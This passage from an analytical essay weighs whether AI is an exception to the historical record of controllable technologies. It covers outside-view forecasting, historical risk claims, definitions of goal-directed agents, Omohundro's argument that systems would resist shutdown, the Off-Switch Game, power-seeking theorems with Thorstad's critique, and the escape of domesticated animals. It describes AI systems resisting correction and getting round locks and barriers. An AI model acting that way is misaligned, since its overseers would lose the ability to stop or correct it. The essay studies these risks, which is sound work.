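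Kahneman and Tversky also give a way of combining the two views. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky put his predictive accuracy at 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The forecast should move six-tenths of the way from the average to his estimate, which gives 8,800. Nobody can calculate this accuracy for predictions about advanced AI, because that requires a record of earlier predictions about comparable systems and their outcomes.

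This method will rarely predict an outcome outside the range of earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can catch a few true exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional, which is usually a serious mistake. That is sound advice for a publisher, who loses a modest sum on each bad guess and can try again with the next book. It is less persuasive when missing a single exception could do irreversible harm.

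In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, criticizes how people use the outside view in arguments. He accepts that it works for a student who always plans to finish homework ten days early and always finishes one day early, because the next assignment is as similar to the past ones as they are to one another, and the same causes are at work. He compares this to drawing balls from a single barrel, and doesn't think forecasts about self-improving AI are like that.

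Robin Hanson treated the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of growth spurts, and used their growth rates to project that the next one would have a doubling time of a week or two. Another writer grouped the same expectation with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky says he could as easily compare self-improving AI to the origin of life. The three comparisons give incompatible forecasts, and nobody can tell which is right until the event has happened.

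Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion, that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his answers had gone well beyond this projection. He thought the two views differed only by degree, and that the important question was how well grounded each side's concepts were. They disagree less than the title of Yudkowsky's essay implies. A base rate is a reasonable place to start, and Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest against people who use it as a reason to ignore further arguments.

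### Whether any evidence could count against "AI is different"

Sceptics of AI risk object that people can use the claim "AI is different" to dismiss any counterexample. If someone points out that people have never permanently lost control of an invention, the reply is that no invention was superintelligent. If someone mentions a practical obstacle, such as the time it takes to build a factory, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Because such a system doesn't exist yet, the sceptics say, people making the claim can assume it has whatever other properties they need, and can dismiss the behaviour of present AI as irrelevant. Sceptics call the claim self-sealing because no observation could make anyone less confident of it. They think this helps explain why people who know the same facts put the chance of catastrophe at anything from 1% to 50%.

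Some arguments that a new technology is an exception deserve criticism, but not all reasoning about unprecedented things does. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but that is weak evidence that AI won't, because there is a much clearer account of how AI could. For some questions, careful reasoning about mechanisms may be the only method available.

Sceptics reply that such reasoning has a poor record. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to national income. People who can't agree on the causes of past events will probably be even worse at deducing the effects of a machine that nobody has built. This is a good reason for modesty, including among optimists. People also disagree about why there has been no accidental nuclear war, and anyone who expects AI to stay under control because nuclear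 weapons did is assuming that this disputed reason will apply again.

### Five earlier claims

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read this in the newspaper and thought of a way to do it. If an atom absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could act on two more atoms, and the reaction would double at each step. He patented the idea and spent years looking for a suitable element. On 21 December 1938, having failed to find one, he suggested that the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, drop it. Within weeks he learned that uranium atoms could split, and by March 1939 he and Walter Zinn had measured about two neutrons for each atom that split.

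Enrico Fermi at first called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. In August 1939 Leo Szilard helped to draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt of a bomb that could destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft. The bomb proved possible, and aircraft could carry it. It was an exception in its power, but not in how well people could control it, since governments have kept hold of nearly all their nuclear weapons.

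The wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere also started as a claim about an unprecedented event. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely, and Konopinski and colleagues ruled it out because the burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, even on pessimistic assumptions. The claim was false, but the physicists were right to check it. Such calculations can go wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

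In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes could escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. They recommended resuming most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. American rules followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next several years as evidence came in. One set of tests found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were much less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. Because scientists took precautions, the lack of an epidemic doesn't show on its own that the fear was unfounded. The tests are better evidence, though they covered accidents and not the deliberate engineering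 of weapons.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bombs need scarce materials and large organisations, he argued, but a small group might be able to make a machine that replicates itself. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Critics replied that he had ignored the ways societies shape technologies and that bans wouldn't work. More than a quarter of a century later, nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine that could spread through the environment, so the claim remains untested. It is unfair to list Joy's warning among the false alarms, as people often do, but he also gave no way to tell when it had failed.

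The last of these claims was about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 critics went to court to stop it, fearing among other things that it could create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Hut and Rees had argued from cosmic rays that colliders were safe, but the critics replied that anything a cosmic ray created would fly straight through the Earth, whereas some products of a head-on collision would be slow enough for gravity to trap. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes could form and grow dangerously, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. This evidence avoids the anthropic shadow, because people would still have been here to notice if the stars were missing. The collider has run at record energies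 since 2010 without any sign of a black hole.

These five cases are famous ones, not a random sample, so Szilard's success doesn't mean that one exception claim in five comes true.

### Four tests

The cases suggest four tests for an exception claim:

1. It names the difference in advance, so that its defenders can't choose a new one whenever the old one fails.
2. It gives a causal path from the difference to the outcome.
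3. It has evidence from outside the disputed case.
4. It states what observation would count against it.

Szilard's claim met all of these criteria once he and Zinn had counted the neutrons. If uranium had given off too few, a chain reaction would have been impossible, and his letter to the Admiralty shows that he was willing to give up the idea. Joy clearly stated how his case differed from earlier technologies, and he could point to living things as proof that replicators spread. But he couldn't say how anyone would build a self-replicating machine, and no number of years without runaway replication would have counted as evidence against his claim.

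The tests show whether investigation can settle a claim, not whether the claim is true. Teller's worry about the atmosphere passed them, since it named a difference and a mechanism and known physics could settle it, but it was false. A claim that fails them may still be true. The tests also help decide who should do the next piece of work. Once critics of the collider had explained why its products might behave differently from those of cosmic rays, repeating that cosmic rays were harmless was no longer enough. If the critics had said only that the machine was unprecedented, there would have been nothing to investigate.

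### Applying the tests to AI

The claim that AI is a normal technology needs the same tests, applied to a claimed similarity to past technologies instead of a claimed difference. Neither this claim nor the claim that AI is an exception easily passes every test.

| Test | "AI is an exception" | "AI is normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | AI does the thinking that earlier tools only assisted | AI spreads at the pace at which people and institutions can adapt |
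| Causal path | From ability to power, and from there to a loss of control if the system resists correction | Slow adoption gives institutions time to apply ordinary safeguards |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Chess and protein structure, where machines overtook people | Electricity and computers for adoption; aviation and reactors for control |
| What would count against it | Rarely stated | AI that takes over the improvement of AI, among other things |

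The best outside evidence that advanced AI is an exception is about ability. oliviahelens recalls that after the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. Since about 2013, the person has added nothing to the computer's play. This is good evidence that a machine can make its human partner useless at a task, but chess programs have never resisted being switched off. Whether greater ability leads to a loss of control depends mainly on whether the system pursues goals of its own.

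It is reasonable to object that AI could be an exception even if the change it brings is gradual. But then slow adoption isn't evidence against the claim that AI is an exception, and people who make that claim should say what evidence would be. One candidate is a long period in which systems able to work unsupervised for weeks keep accepting correction, even when testers give them strong reasons and real opportunities to resist it.

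The claim that AI is a normal technology does better on this test. Narayanan's condition about recursive self-improvement is a real one, and his essay with Kapoor also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. oliviahelens thinks events have falsified these predictions or soon will. But both the condition and the predictions concern what AI can do. The claim that people can keep control of AI needs its own condition, such as a developer and a government trying for weeks to stop an AI system and failing.

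Part of the normality claim is also hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. As oliviahelens points out, this credits every improvement in AI to the people using it, so almost no improvement could count as AI overtaking them. Narayanan and Kapoor do make an exception for fields such as chess, where they attribute the machines' advantage to speed. oliviahelens answers that machines also overtook people at predicting protein structures, which was never a matter of speed.

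Appeals to continuity have a similar weakness. Forecasters have wrongly predicted many dramatic breaks with the past, but dismissing every new prediction for that reason would mean never expecting a change larger than all earlier ones. Rutherford's scepticism about atomic power in 1933 was consistent with past experience, but he was wrong because he didn't know about the nuclear chain reaction, which Szilard conceived soon afterwards.

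## Testing whether goals are the difference that matters

People who call AI an exception most often point to goals, because a system that is trying to achieve something might work around anyone who wants to stop it. For this argument to pass the four tests for exception claims, they have to give a checkable definition of having a goal and then explain, step by step, how the goal could lead to a loss of control.

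### Two ways to tell whether a system has goals

A *goal-directed system* selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome and changes its actions when something gets in the way. This clearly describes a person looking for her keys, but people also say that a car doesn't want to start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such descriptions by how well they predict behavior. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its makeup and the laws of physics. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

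Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, something that acts to reach a goal. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to see which description better predicts the behaviour. A falling stone comes out as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that suggested moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is by far the shorter description.

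In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its previous move and the square in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose the triangle, already moving right, takes ten more steps across empty squares towards the red balloon, and no other balloon lies that way. By their formulas, this path has a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises from 50% to about 87%. This probability depends on which devices and goals the observer considered beforehand, which is why they call their definition relative.

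Behaviour alone can also mislead. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but nobody would call it an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore look at what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

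Their worked example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse passes the test if it learns of either change and switches sides. It must have a way to learn of the change, because even a very clever mouse couldn't adapt otherwise.

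A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep turning the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because it no longer learns. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

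Copies of the Conficker worm couldn't adapt by themselves, but the worm's creators adapted it. So some cases in the record of past technologies did involve goals, though the goals belonged to people.

### A thermostat, an autopilot, a missile and a software agent

Most of the machines that seem to pursue something fail the causal test as well.

| System | Does it adjust to disturbances? | Does it adjust if its actions have different effects? | Could it treat a shutdown as an obstacle? |
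|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, to the weather | No, it would go on "heating" with a cooler | No |
| Ordinary autopilot | Yes, to gusts of wind | No, with reversed controls it would push the nose the wrong way | No, it has no information about who might disconnect it |
| Homing missile | Yes, to the target's turns | No, with reversed fins it would steer away | No, it responds only to its target |
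| Software agent built on a language model | Yes, to errors and missing files | Often, if it can see the results | Yes, if it can find out about the shutdown and affect it |

The missile is the most misleading of these because it seems to respond to an obstacle. When a pilot turns to escape, the missile turns too, following a fixed rule that links the target's direction to the angle of its fins. On test ranges, safety officers can destroy a stray missile by radio, and its guidance system will do nothing to avoid the signal. Engineers have tested autopilots that estimate the effect of the controls during flight and compensate for damage. Those would pass a narrow version of the test, though they couldn't represent a pilot reaching for the disconnect button.

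A software agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. If a command fails while the agent is repairing a program, it can look for another that does the same job. Its model may be as frozen as any other trained program, but the agent can adapt to what it reads while it works, so the remark about frozen programs is a poor guide to such agents. This ability to adapt is general, so an agent that can get round a locked file can, in principle, get round a locked account, which an administrator may have locked to stop the agent. Whether agents do this in practice depends on how developers trained them.

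### From a goal to resistance

The worry predates any system that could justify it. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded and named cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, wrote in *Science* that this might not be enough, because machines can act so fast that people see what has gone wrong only after it has happened. If people can't interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, he argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

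The danger Wiener described requires only speed and a badly chosen purpose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added the problem of resistance, arguing in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains the resistance to shutdown by noting that a robot can't play good chess if it is off. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them" (*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, 2013), not a fear of death.

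Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The system selects actions that it expects to bring about some outcome.
2. It can tell that the outcome is less likely if someone stops or corrects it.
3. Some of the actions open to it would make stopping or correcting it harder.
4. Nothing else in its goals outweighs the advantage of taking them.
5. So it takes them.

If all five hold, the system may respond to a safeguard that works on a passive hazard. Suppose four independent barriers each fail one time in ten. A leak or a fire that gets one chance at each will pass all four about once in 10,000 times. A system that can try each barrier twenty times, and keeps its progress, will pass all four about 60% of the time. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. If someone does, the barriers also work as alarms, so monitoring matters more against such a system than against a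 leak.

An AI system that resists human control may also fail. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction, which begins with people failing to specify what they want and includes an AI system that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. That level of intelligence makes the loss of control permanent, since the system could anticipate attempts to regain control. If a weaker system resisted, people could recover from the loss, though it might be very damaging.

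### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro's robot is a single example, and the argument is much stronger if the same thing holds for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for simplified environments. In their example, an agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't reverse any of these choices. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every location a score. An agent that cares about its average score in the long run will try to end up in the best place to stay. It can stay forever in four places, one of which is the off state, so if the scores are random, being off is best in at most a quarter of cases. With a thousand such places, it would be best in at most one case in a thousand.

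The proof relies on swapping scores. If shutting down is best for a goal, exchanging the score of the off state with that of a place in the right-hand room produces a goal for which staying on is best. Every goal that favours shutdown has such a partner, so shutdown can't be best for a majority of the rearrangements of a set of scores. When there are several other places to stay, it is best for only a minority.

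Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the best total score that the agent can get starting from state s, and R is the score of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts compared with the step before it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two scores, so by this measure avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power.

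The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite problems where the agent can see its whole situation. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to trained systems, which are rarely optimal, but they haven't proved this. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that their results don't account for designers' efforts to choose good reward functions.

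### Thorstad's criticism

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doesn't dispute the proofs but argues that people use them to support a much stronger claim. Power would help an agent achieve many goals, so it may be true that many agents would seek some power, but it doesn't follow that they would seek so much that humanity would permanently lose its own. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the same way, the theorems are compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best possible position to save the whales.

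He also thinks that counting goals is a poor way to predict behaviour. If he met an old lady crossing the street, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reordering his preferences would favour a crime. But it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Thorstad (2024) makes a related point about designers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The important question is which goals AI systems will have after people have tried to give them good ones, and the theorems assume almost nothing about those people.

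In another objection, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that going there is the best choice for most goals. If that is true, offering an agent Dreamland is an easy way to get it to retire. If instead a sensible agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being off, the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

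This seems right about the counting argument, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument. A robot that wants to win chess games against real opponents can't do so in Dreamland or when switched off, so neither serves its goal. The important question is whether the system's actual goal depends on something that stops when the system does. Thorstad's point about randomness can also support the opposite conclusion, because developers don't train AI agents on random goals. They train them to finish long tasks despite setbacks, which may make persistence more common than it would be by chance.

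Much of his criticism concerns catastrophe, but a loss of control need not be catastrophic. A system that kept running for a week after its developer had tried to stop it would count as a loss of institutional control, even if its only goal was to finish a spreadsheet. His objections apply more strongly to permanent loss of control. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that, without further assumptions, only a few aims are common to many goals, such as keeping options open and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

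Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable systems will understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as the systems in older thought experiments. But it only shows what a model says about an imaginary case, and a system with access to real tools may behave differently when a safeguard blocks it from finishing a task.

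### Where the chain can break

The argument from goals to resistance fails if any one of its steps does, and developers have some influence over several of them.

A system that plans only a short way ahead has little to gain from staying switched on. In Turner and colleagues' maze, an agent that cares only about its next step is as likely to go left as right, even though the right-hand room offers more choices later, if every location's score is drawn from the same distribution. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is similar. But customers will pay more for a system that can work unsupervised for days, and such a system has more to lose from an interruption.

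Weak planning breaks the chain at the second or third step. A system that doesn't know it has an off switch, or can't work out how to reach it, won't disable it. This protects people from most current programs, but the protection weakens as systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of least privilege gives more durable protection, because a system without access to the switch can't disable it however well it plans. But this works only while people keep the restrictions in place, and they have to do so while giving the system enough access to be useful.

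The most thorough solution is a goal that includes deference, but such a goal is hard to write. If a robot gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being off, it has a reason to protect itself. If it gets 12 for being off, it will try to get someone to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to fix this by adjusting the robot's scores, which at best made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

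"The Off-Switch Game", a paper co-written by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, proposes making the robot uncertain about its objective. In the game, the robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. It aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of leaving her 10 worse off. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she stops the plan when it is bad for her and otherwise lets it go ahead, waiting is worth 6 on average, since the losses never happen. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from her decision whether the plan is good for her.

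If the person judges perfectly, the robot's gain from waiting is the average of max(U, 0) minus the larger of U's average and 0, where U is the plan's value and both averages are taken over the robot's belief about U. For any such belief, the gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is already sure whether the plan is good or bad.

Mistakes by the person reduce the gain from waiting. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which drops below 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. That limit on her error rate falls to 5% if the robot is 95% sure of its plan, and to 1% if it is 99% sure. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if it thinks she errs less often than it does. Overriding a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler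 to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a very capable AI system might come to see adults the same way, and perhaps be right on most questions but disastrously wrong on a few.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the person communicates her preferences to the robot and the robot estimates them. If she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her preferences, and even that may not be enough. Both versions assume that designers have given the robot the goal of serving the person's interests. The off-switch game therefore proves that a system with goals won't necessarily resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a system that behaves this way.

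### What goals do to the prior

The argument about goals changes the forecast because the record contains hardly any system that had them. A forecaster can split the estimate into two possibilities. With probability w, the *carry-over probability*, advanced AI has the same failure rate as past technologies, p1. Otherwise the record doesn't apply, and the rate is some other number, p2. The overall probability is

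w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2

She could set p1 to 0.045, Freitas-Groff's estimate for extinction. That is also the estimate for permanent loss of control if none of his ten kinds of invention permanently escaped control. With w = 0.5 and, purely for illustration, p2 = 0.5, the result is 0.0225 + 0.25, or about 0.27. About 92% of it comes from p2.

| | p2 = 0.01 | p2 = 0.1 | p2 = 0.5 | p2 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
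| w = 0.9 | 4% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| w = 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 27% | 47% |
| w = 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The choice of prior for the clean record matters much less than the value of p2. After ten clean cases, different priors gave estimates of p1 from 0.7% to 8.3%. With w and p2 both at 0.5, that range moves the final answer only from 25% to 29%. Changing p2 from 10% to 90% moves it from 7% to 47%.

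The record can't be used to estimate p2 because it has no cases of the right kind. Without such cases, the estimate stays where it started, which is 0.5 under the Jeffreys prior (the illustrative figure) and 0.01 for a forecaster who starts there. Counting more aircraft or reactors would only make the estimate of p1 more precise. Only things that come closer to having goals, such as animals that escape or AI agents that work around restrictions, can provide much evidence about p2.

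The record doesn't settle w either, since someone has to judge how much goals matter before applying it. A person who thinks the past is partly relevant may not want to choose between two extremes, and could instead count each past invention as a fraction of a relevant case. If ten inventions count as one real test, the Jeffreys formula gives 1/4, and if they count as five tests, it gives 1/12. The answer still depends on how relevant she judges the past to be.

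Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would set w high. Engineers and institutions controlled past technologies by limiting what they could do, and on this view the same methods work whether or not a technology has a goal. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control AI without first aligning it is in effect an argument for a high w. Someone who expects AI to be an exception would set w low, because past safeguards never had to withstand a capable system looking for ways round them.

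Other arguments bear mainly on p2. Thorstad can accept that AI systems will have goals, and that w is therefore low, but still put p2 far below 0.5. Suppose he gave a 30% chance that such a system would seriously resist correction and a 20% chance that people would then never regain control. His p2 for losses through resistance would be 6%, and with w at 0.5 the overall figure would be about 5%. A pessimist who put those chances at 80% and 60% would get a p2 of 48% and an overall figure of 26%. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this could remain even if the two agreed on every accident in the record and on what a goal is. They would still have to argue about how often a system with goals would resist and how often people would regain control.

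## Adding domesticated animals to the record

Domesticated animals are the first cases in the record that bear directly on p2, the chance of permanently losing control of a system with goals. A cow looks for food, avoids pain and tries another way out when someone shuts a gate. Farmers have nevertheless controlled cattle for about 10,000 years and decide when most of them die. A system can evidently have goals and still remain under human control, so the comparison with AI depends on what made these animals controllable.

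### Fourteen species out of 148

People domesticate a species by controlling its food and breeding. AZoLifeSciences' *The Domestication of Crops and Animals throughout Agricultural History* distinguishes this from taming an animal born in the wild. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of wild land mammals that weigh more than about 45 kg and eat plants or a mixed diet. People had domesticated 14 of them before the twentieth century, and only cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses became important across most of the world.

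Diamond named six requirements for domestication and thought that failing any one was enough to rule a species out. Meat-eaters fail because they are too expensive to feed, and slow growers fail because they take too long to become useful. A University of Houston summary of his list gives the example of elephants, which need fifteen years to mature. The animals must also breed in captivity. According to Live Science's *Why Can't All Animals Be Domesticated?*, the ancient Egyptians prized pet cheetahs, but cheetahs won't mate without an elaborate courtship that includes running long distances together.

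The other three conditions are about control. The species must be fairly docile, unlike the African buffalo. It mustn't panic easily, as gazelles do when they throw themselves against a fence. It should also live in groups with a settled ranking, so that a keeper can take the leader's place. Close relatives can differ on these points. Zebras, unlike horses, become dangerous as they age and tend to bite without letting go.

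Critics of the figure doubt that the other 134 species were all unsuitable. Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild, Domesticating Them Not So Difficult* argues that animals are only as wild as they need to be to survive. New Zealand farmers have kept red deer in large herds since the 1970s. People who already had cattle also had little reason to spend centuries domesticating buffalo. Diamond answered that African and American peoples quickly adopted Eurasian livestock when it reached them, so they wanted large animals and must have lacked good candidates. That is only partly convincing, because adopting domesticated cattle is much easier than domesticating wild buffalo.

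The count also depends on how domestication is defined, which specialists still dispute. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a critic's remark that their definition removes the distinction between domesticated animals and those that merely live around people. A looser definition would add species, but only by requiring less human control.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

Fences and food give a keeper day-to-day control. Breeding has a more lasting effect, because a farmer who slaughters an aggressive bull before it mates makes the next generation a little calmer. Geneticists estimate this effect with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents differ from their generation's average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in the next generation's average. If the parents score 10 points above average for tameness and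 h² is 0.35, their offspring should score about 3.5 points above it.

The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known test of this in 1959. His team kept silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, on a farm in Siberia. An experimenter regularly offered each cub food while trying to stroke it, and the team scored the cub's reaction. They bred only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from inheritance. For comparison, they kept an unselected group and later bred another group for aggression.

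According to *The domestication of the larynx*, some foxes were wagging their tails within six generations, and some had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails, traits nobody had selected for. About 18% of cubs were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes.

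In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual account of the experiment. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, so they weren't wild. According to *Being a Dog*, the foxes had been selected for docility for more than 50 generations before the experiment. Lord and colleagues argued that some supposed by-products of tameness, such as spotted coats, were already present in the Canadian foxes. A later comparison of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports their argument. The skulls of wild foxes differed more from those of farmed foxes than the skulls of tame and unselected farmed foxes differed from each other, though the samples were small.

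Biologists also doubt that domestic species share one set of physical changes. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domesticated mammals have only some of them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* gives a rival explanation for the changes that recur.

The result that matters for control still holds. The tame and aggressive foxes came from the same farmed stock and diverged because people chose different parents. Selection for tameness also worked when researchers repeated it on wild-caught rats. The starting point was easier than it seemed, though, because fur farmers had spent decades removing foxes that couldn't live or breed in cages.

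### Attacks, feral herds and the bees released in Brazil

Dogs are probably the most thoroughly domesticated animals, and they still attack people. They killed 468 people in the United States between 2011 and 2021, or about 43 a year in a country with some 80 million dogs. Cattle kill roughly 20 Americans a year, most of them farm workers. Worldwide, rabies kills an estimated 59,000 people a year, nearly all of them infected by dogs, largely in places where dogs roam freely and few are vaccinated. Keepers lose operator control when an animal attacks, but institutions remain in control and can restrict a whole breed as well as deal with the individual animal. England and Wales, for example, banned the breeding and sale of American XL Bully dogs at the end of 2023.

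Some domesticated populations have gone feral, meaning that they live and breed without human control. Importers brought camels to Australia in the nineteenth century to carry goods across the desert, and many owners turned them loose when lorries replaced them in the 1920s. By 2008 several hundred thousand feral camels, perhaps a million, were trampling waterholes and breaking fences. A government programme removed about 160,000 between 2009 and 2013, but feral herds remain.

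Feral animals are easier to eradicate on islands. Conservationists in the Galápagos removed well over 100,000 feral goats from Santiago and northern Isabela by 2006, mostly by shooting them from helicopters. To find the last ones, they released radio-collared goats, which sought out other goats and led hunters to them.

The most serious escape began when the Brazilian government asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr for a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* recounts that he brought 36 African queens to a research station in São Paulo state in 1956 and crossed them with European drones. The hives had queen excluders, grids that let workers through but keep the larger queen in. In October 1957 a local beekeeper removed the grids, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

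Queens mate in flight, often far from the hive, so the escaped bees bred with the European ones already in Brazil. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* reports that the hybrids reached Mexico in 1986. They reached Texas in 1990, although American and Mexican officials had set traps for swarms in southern Mexico. They now live from northern Argentina to the central and southern United States. *Massive envenomations by bees in French Guiana* reports that up to half of an Africanised colony may defend it, compared with about a tenth of a European one. Venezuela recorded more than 400 deaths from bee attacks in 15 years.

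Nobody has recaptured the released bees, but beekeepers in Brazil learned to work with them. The bees even have an advantage, since they survive without treatment for the Varroa mite, a parasite that devastates European colonies. *Bee Updated* doesn't regard honeybees as domesticated, because thousands of years of beekeeping have not produced the usual signs, such as greater tameness. The release is therefore better evidence about loosely controlled breeding stock than about animals like sheep.

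| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
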